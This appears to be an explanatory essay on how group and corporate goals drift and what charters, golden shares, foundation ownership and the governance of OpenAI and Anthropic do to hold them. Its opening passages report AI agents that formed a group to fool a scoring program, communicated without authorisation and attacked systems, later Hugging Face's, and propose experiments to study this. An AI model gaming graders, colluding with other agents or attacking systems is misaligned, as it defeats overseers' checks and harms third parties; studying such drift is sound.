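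This makes it harder to tell what the group changed in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the model, so some of the agents' apparent drift may have been a tendency they already had before they formed a group. But Atif and colleagues' characters talked in pairs and had nothing to gain from agreement, so their stability is weak evidence about agents that are stuck on a task and can get help by joining a group.

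### What repeated runs could settle

Researchers could recreate the conditions of the incident in a closed simulation with imitation targets and run it many times. They would first record what each agent did alone. Once a group had formed around fooling the scoring program, they would tell every agent that the program did not check how answers were obtained. Agents whose only goal was to pass would submit their answers and stop. If agents instead kept attacking systems to learn about the scoring, the project would have outlasted its original reason.

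A second experiment would stop the group halfway and restart it in four ways, with either the same agents or new ones, and with either the old messages or an empty board. If new agents took up the purpose only when they could read the old messages, the purpose would be passed on through the messages. If the original agents resumed it on an empty board and new agents did not, it would depend on what the original agents remembered. New agents might also arrive at the same purpose with an empty board. Erasing messages or replacing agents would then do little to remove it, and a developer would have to change the model or the task.

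The mixed town needs a similar comparison. Two Claude agents could live with eight peaceful neighbours in some runs and eight violent ones in others, with the roles assigned at random. If the Claude agents consistently committed crimes only among violent neighbours, the neighbours would probably be the cause. If a few crimes occurred equally often in both settings, there would be no reason to blame the neighbours for the three crimes in the published run.

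## Can rules and ownership hold a group's goals in place?

Many founders of companies and charities use legal means to fix the organisation's purpose in advance. But a group's goal can shift because members change their minds, because some members gain influence, or because new people replace them. Most legal devices prevent only one or two of these changes.

On the board of five hospital trustees, three of whom favour generous free care, one change of mind or one retirement is enough to cut it under majority voting. If changing the policy takes four votes out of five, at least two of the three generous trustees have to change their minds or leave. Such a supermajority rule slows all three routes but closes none of them. Other devices work differently:

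- A purpose clause in a charter limits what a board may lawfully do, whoever sits on it. It has little effect unless somebody with the right to sue notices a breach.
- A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale, however many ordinary shares other people buy. It fixes the weights, but the holder can still have a change of mind. Founders' shares with extra votes have a similar effect.
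- Foundation ownership puts control of a company in the hands of a body that has no owners of its own. This blocks a change of owners, though the foundation's board still changes as its members retire.
- A benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law consider a public purpose as well as profit. They can no longer claim that the law forces them to put profit first, but all three routes stay open.

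### How a buyer can change a company's goal

New owners are the main danger to the goals of a company whose shares anyone can buy. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that such companies tend towards profit even if most of their shareholders care about other things, a tendency they call "amoral drift".

Suppose a company with a million shares will run its factory for one year, pay out the profit and close. Run cleanly, the factory earns $100 million. Run dirtily, it earns $150 million but does $60 million of damage to people who live nearby. Let λ be the weight that a shareholder gives to a dollar of damage to others. The shareholder votes for the clean method if

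100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ must be more than 5/6, or about 0.83. If every shareholder's λ is 0.9, they would all vote to stay clean, and each share is worth $100.

Now a buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for every share. The buyer also announces that if they gain a majority, they will force out the remaining shareholders at $110 a share. The table shows what one shareholder gets.

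| | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the share | $120 | $120 |
| Keep the share | $100 | $110 |

Selling pays better either way. Someone who owns one share in a million will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so they feel hardly any responsibility for it. All the shareholders sell, and the buyer pays $120 million for a company that will earn $150 million. The company has changed owners without anyone's values changing, much as the aid workers' association changed course by admitting new members.

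A takeover in the other direction would lose money. Someone who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 million for it and would then own a company worth $100 million, so each concerned citizen would prefer that somebody else do it.

Hart and Zingales think that American law now prevents the crudest version of this. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies are registered, have made it hard for a buyer to pay late sellers much less than early ones, and a common takeover defence, the poison pill, in effect forces the buyer to win a shareholder vote. Shareholders who vote as if their own vote will decide the outcome would keep this company clean. But some drift may remain, because many directors and fund managers believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's opinion, that they have a duty to maximise the share price.

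The argument also depends on people feeling responsible only for outcomes they decide. ProMarket explains that the prediction changes if shareholders follow Kant's principle of acting only as they would want everyone to act. More recently, Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* describes a dramatic rise in shareholder activity on social and environmental issues, some of it supporting steps that may lower a company's market value.

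### Companies that belong to foundations

Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder gives shares to a foundation and cannot take them back. Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that the foundation's board usually chooses its own successors, and that a government agency must approve any change to the charter. The agency can also replace the board, though it rarely does.

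Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30 per cent chance of surviving past the age of 40, compared with 10 per cent for other companies. But a typical founder might set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the business, so companies that fail young never become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached the age of 30. Of these, 30 per cent of the foundation-owned ones did not survive to 60, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

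Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers defined survival. They counted a company as closed if another company absorbed it, and a foundation whose charter requires it to preserve its company will seldom agree to such a deal. The foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38. After adjusting for size and performance, Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference in closures between foundation-owned and family-owned companies, so a committed owner may matter more than the legal form. They also think it very likely that founders who choose a foundation were already thinking long term.

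Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should perform badly, because nobody gets rich by making them efficient. The evidence Thomsen reviews is mixed. A study of all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 found lower returns and slower sales growth overall, but the large ones earned higher returns than other large companies. In Germany, Draheim and Franke (2017) found slightly weaker financial performance than at comparable firms. The foundations do not seem to have protected failing managers, since more managers left after a loss than at family firms. Slow growth may matter more to a founder with a cause, since faster-growing rivals without one can take over the industry.

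The main purpose of most of these foundations is to keep the company going. Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations that put charity ahead of business. So their results are good evidence that ownership can preserve a company, but they do not show that it can keep a company loyal to a cause that costs money.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no owners. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2015) said it would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The version now on the company's website has a sentence about spreading AI as broadly and evenly "as possible". Two copies made the week of the announcement, in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), have "as is possible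 safely". It is unclear when "safely" disappeared, but anyone checking a group against its founding statement should look for an early copy.

By 2019 the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI (2019) set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors had to accept that the company's charter came before their returns, and directors with a financial stake could not vote on decisions where the two conflicted. OpenAI also kept the option to change the structure "as the world changes".

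The nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. The rules had not changed, but the staff had a great deal of influence that the rules did not mention.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed restructuring into a Delaware public benefit corporation and a separate nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, that nonprofit would have done philanthropic work with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required and give the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. When a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California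 to protect the charity's assets, OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). But OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after pressure from California and Delaware, according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the company at the restructuring in October 2025, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Ordinary shares have replaced the capped ones, so investors' returns are no longer limited. If investors had put in $10 billion, all capped at 100 times, the cap would have limited their returns to $1 trillion.

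| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms unless the company succeeds on an enormous scale, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. (It can also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.)

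An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out how the nonprofit keeps control of the company. The nonprofit holds "Class N" shares, which work much like a golden share. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called these last two terms "silver linings". But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and it needs to give the state only 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken them or change the company's mission. The protection therefore depends on who sits on that board and what they think.

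### What happened to "safely"

OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. Its *Form 990* (2025), a tax return for 2024, gives the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the earlier wording referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" without a need for financial return.

OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022, according to the programmer Simon Willison, who compared the returns year by year, although Fortune (2026) reported that every previous return had included it. Because the word appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, its removal is weaker evidence of a change of heart than the headlines suggested. Still, when OpenAI announced its mission in 2019, it said it would pursue that mission mainly by trying to build safe artificial general intelligence, and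 the new wording has nothing similar. The removal of the words about financial return is more significant, because a company that plans to sell shares to the public would find them hard to defend.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, says its mission has not changed since 2015. That may be true of a mission stated so generally, but almost anything OpenAI does could count as benefiting humanity.

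Critics have looked instead at what the nonprofit does. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) now cites some evidence to the contrary. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But the campaigners found no sign that the nonprofit had its own staff to oversee the company. Kolter was still the only director who did not sit on both boards, although OpenAI had promised to name a second by late October 2026. It is also not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

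Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued to undo its conversion. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that a judge dismissed the case in May after the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In June, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a sale of shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

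Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors through shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. The trustees are supposed to make sure the company pursues both profit and its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

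The trustees are neither employees of the company nor investors in it.

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public. While preparing for the sale, it planned to give its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other founders shares with extra votes, which could protect them from outside shareholders.

If such shares give the founders most of the votes, no outside buyer can do to Anthropic what the bidder did to the clean factory, even by buying every share on the market. But investors also could not outvote the founders if the founders began to put money first or pursued the mission incompetently. The main check would be the trust, which could elect directors willing to remove the founders from their jobs. Since the trustees have no money in the company, they have less reason to favour profit, but they also lose no money if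 they are inattentive.

The terms of the trust can also change. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, most changes needed the consent of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the company presented as a failsafe. If that rule still applies and the founders' extra votes count towards it, founders with a majority could block such a change alone but might need other investors' votes to pass one.

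Both companies have also revised promises that these devices do not cover. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety policy that Not For Private Gain considers a "watered-down version" of the first. The first, which is still in force, requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The second does not, and it is the only one that exposes the company to penalties under Californian law.

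Hart and Zingales discuss a dilemma like Anthropic's. If a clean company has one dirty rival with lower costs, the rival may take the whole market and do more damage than the clean company would have done by turning dirty. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. Whatever the answer, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed what they had promised to do without altering their missions, so a device that protects only the mission statement can still let the operative goal drift.

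### When a fixed purpose goes wrong

Safeguards against bad changes also block good ones. If OpenAI's founders had made their 2015 hopes for openness a permanent duty to publish all its work, the company would now have to release the code of a model it rates as a critical hacking risk. On the hospital board, the four-vote rule would let two of the five trustees preserve generous free care even if the other three had concluded that it was bankrupting the hospital.

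Broad wording avoids this problem but gives power to whoever interprets it. OpenAI's safety committee has a say over "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain points out that the company has not published how it interprets that phrase. The committee could run much of the business if the phrase covers any product that might upset a teenager, but it may seldom have anything to decide if the phrase covers only catastrophic risks.

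Denmark gives some of this power to an outside agency, which can check that a foundation's board obeys the charter but cannot interfere in business decisions. The agency must be competent and honest, and Thomsen suspects it is not a coincidence that foundation ownership is most common in countries with little corruption. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen writes that the model also needs exceptional leadership.

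Hart and Zingales think a board that picks its own like-minded successors suits charities better than businesses. A charity mainly decides whom to give money to, which is largely a matter of taste. Charities usually follow their founders' wishes, although the Ford Foundation is a well-known exception. A business depends more on competence, and a board that nobody can remove may keep bad managers for years.

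### How to tell whether a device works

Rules and ownership structures meant to protect a group's purpose are tested only when keeping to that purpose costs money. If one of the delays that Kolter described let a rival release its model first, that would be good evidence that the committee can restrain OpenAI. A two-day delay in a quiet month would be much weaker evidence, so OpenAI would have to disclose what each delay cost it commercially.

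A committee that never blocks anything is harder to judge. It may approve whatever it sees, or managers may drop plans they expect it to reject. A record of which plans managers dropped, and why, would help to distinguish the two.

To test whether a device such as a foundation keeps a company to its purpose, researchers need to compare companies where the reason for having one is unrelated to the founder's values. Thomsen and colleagues mention that some founders set up a foundation because they have no descendants able or willing to take over. Researchers could compare companies whose founders had no children with companies whose founders had several, and track for decades how much each spent on its original purpose. If the companies of childless founders had foundations more often and kept to their purposes better, the foundations would be a likely cause, provided childless founders did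 not run their companies differently in other ways.

Researchers could test for amoral drift using changes in takeover law. American states restricted hostile takeovers at different times, many in the 1980s. If Hart and Zingales are right, companies with many small shareholders should have treated their workers and surroundings better after their state restricted takeovers, while companies with one controlling owner should have changed little.
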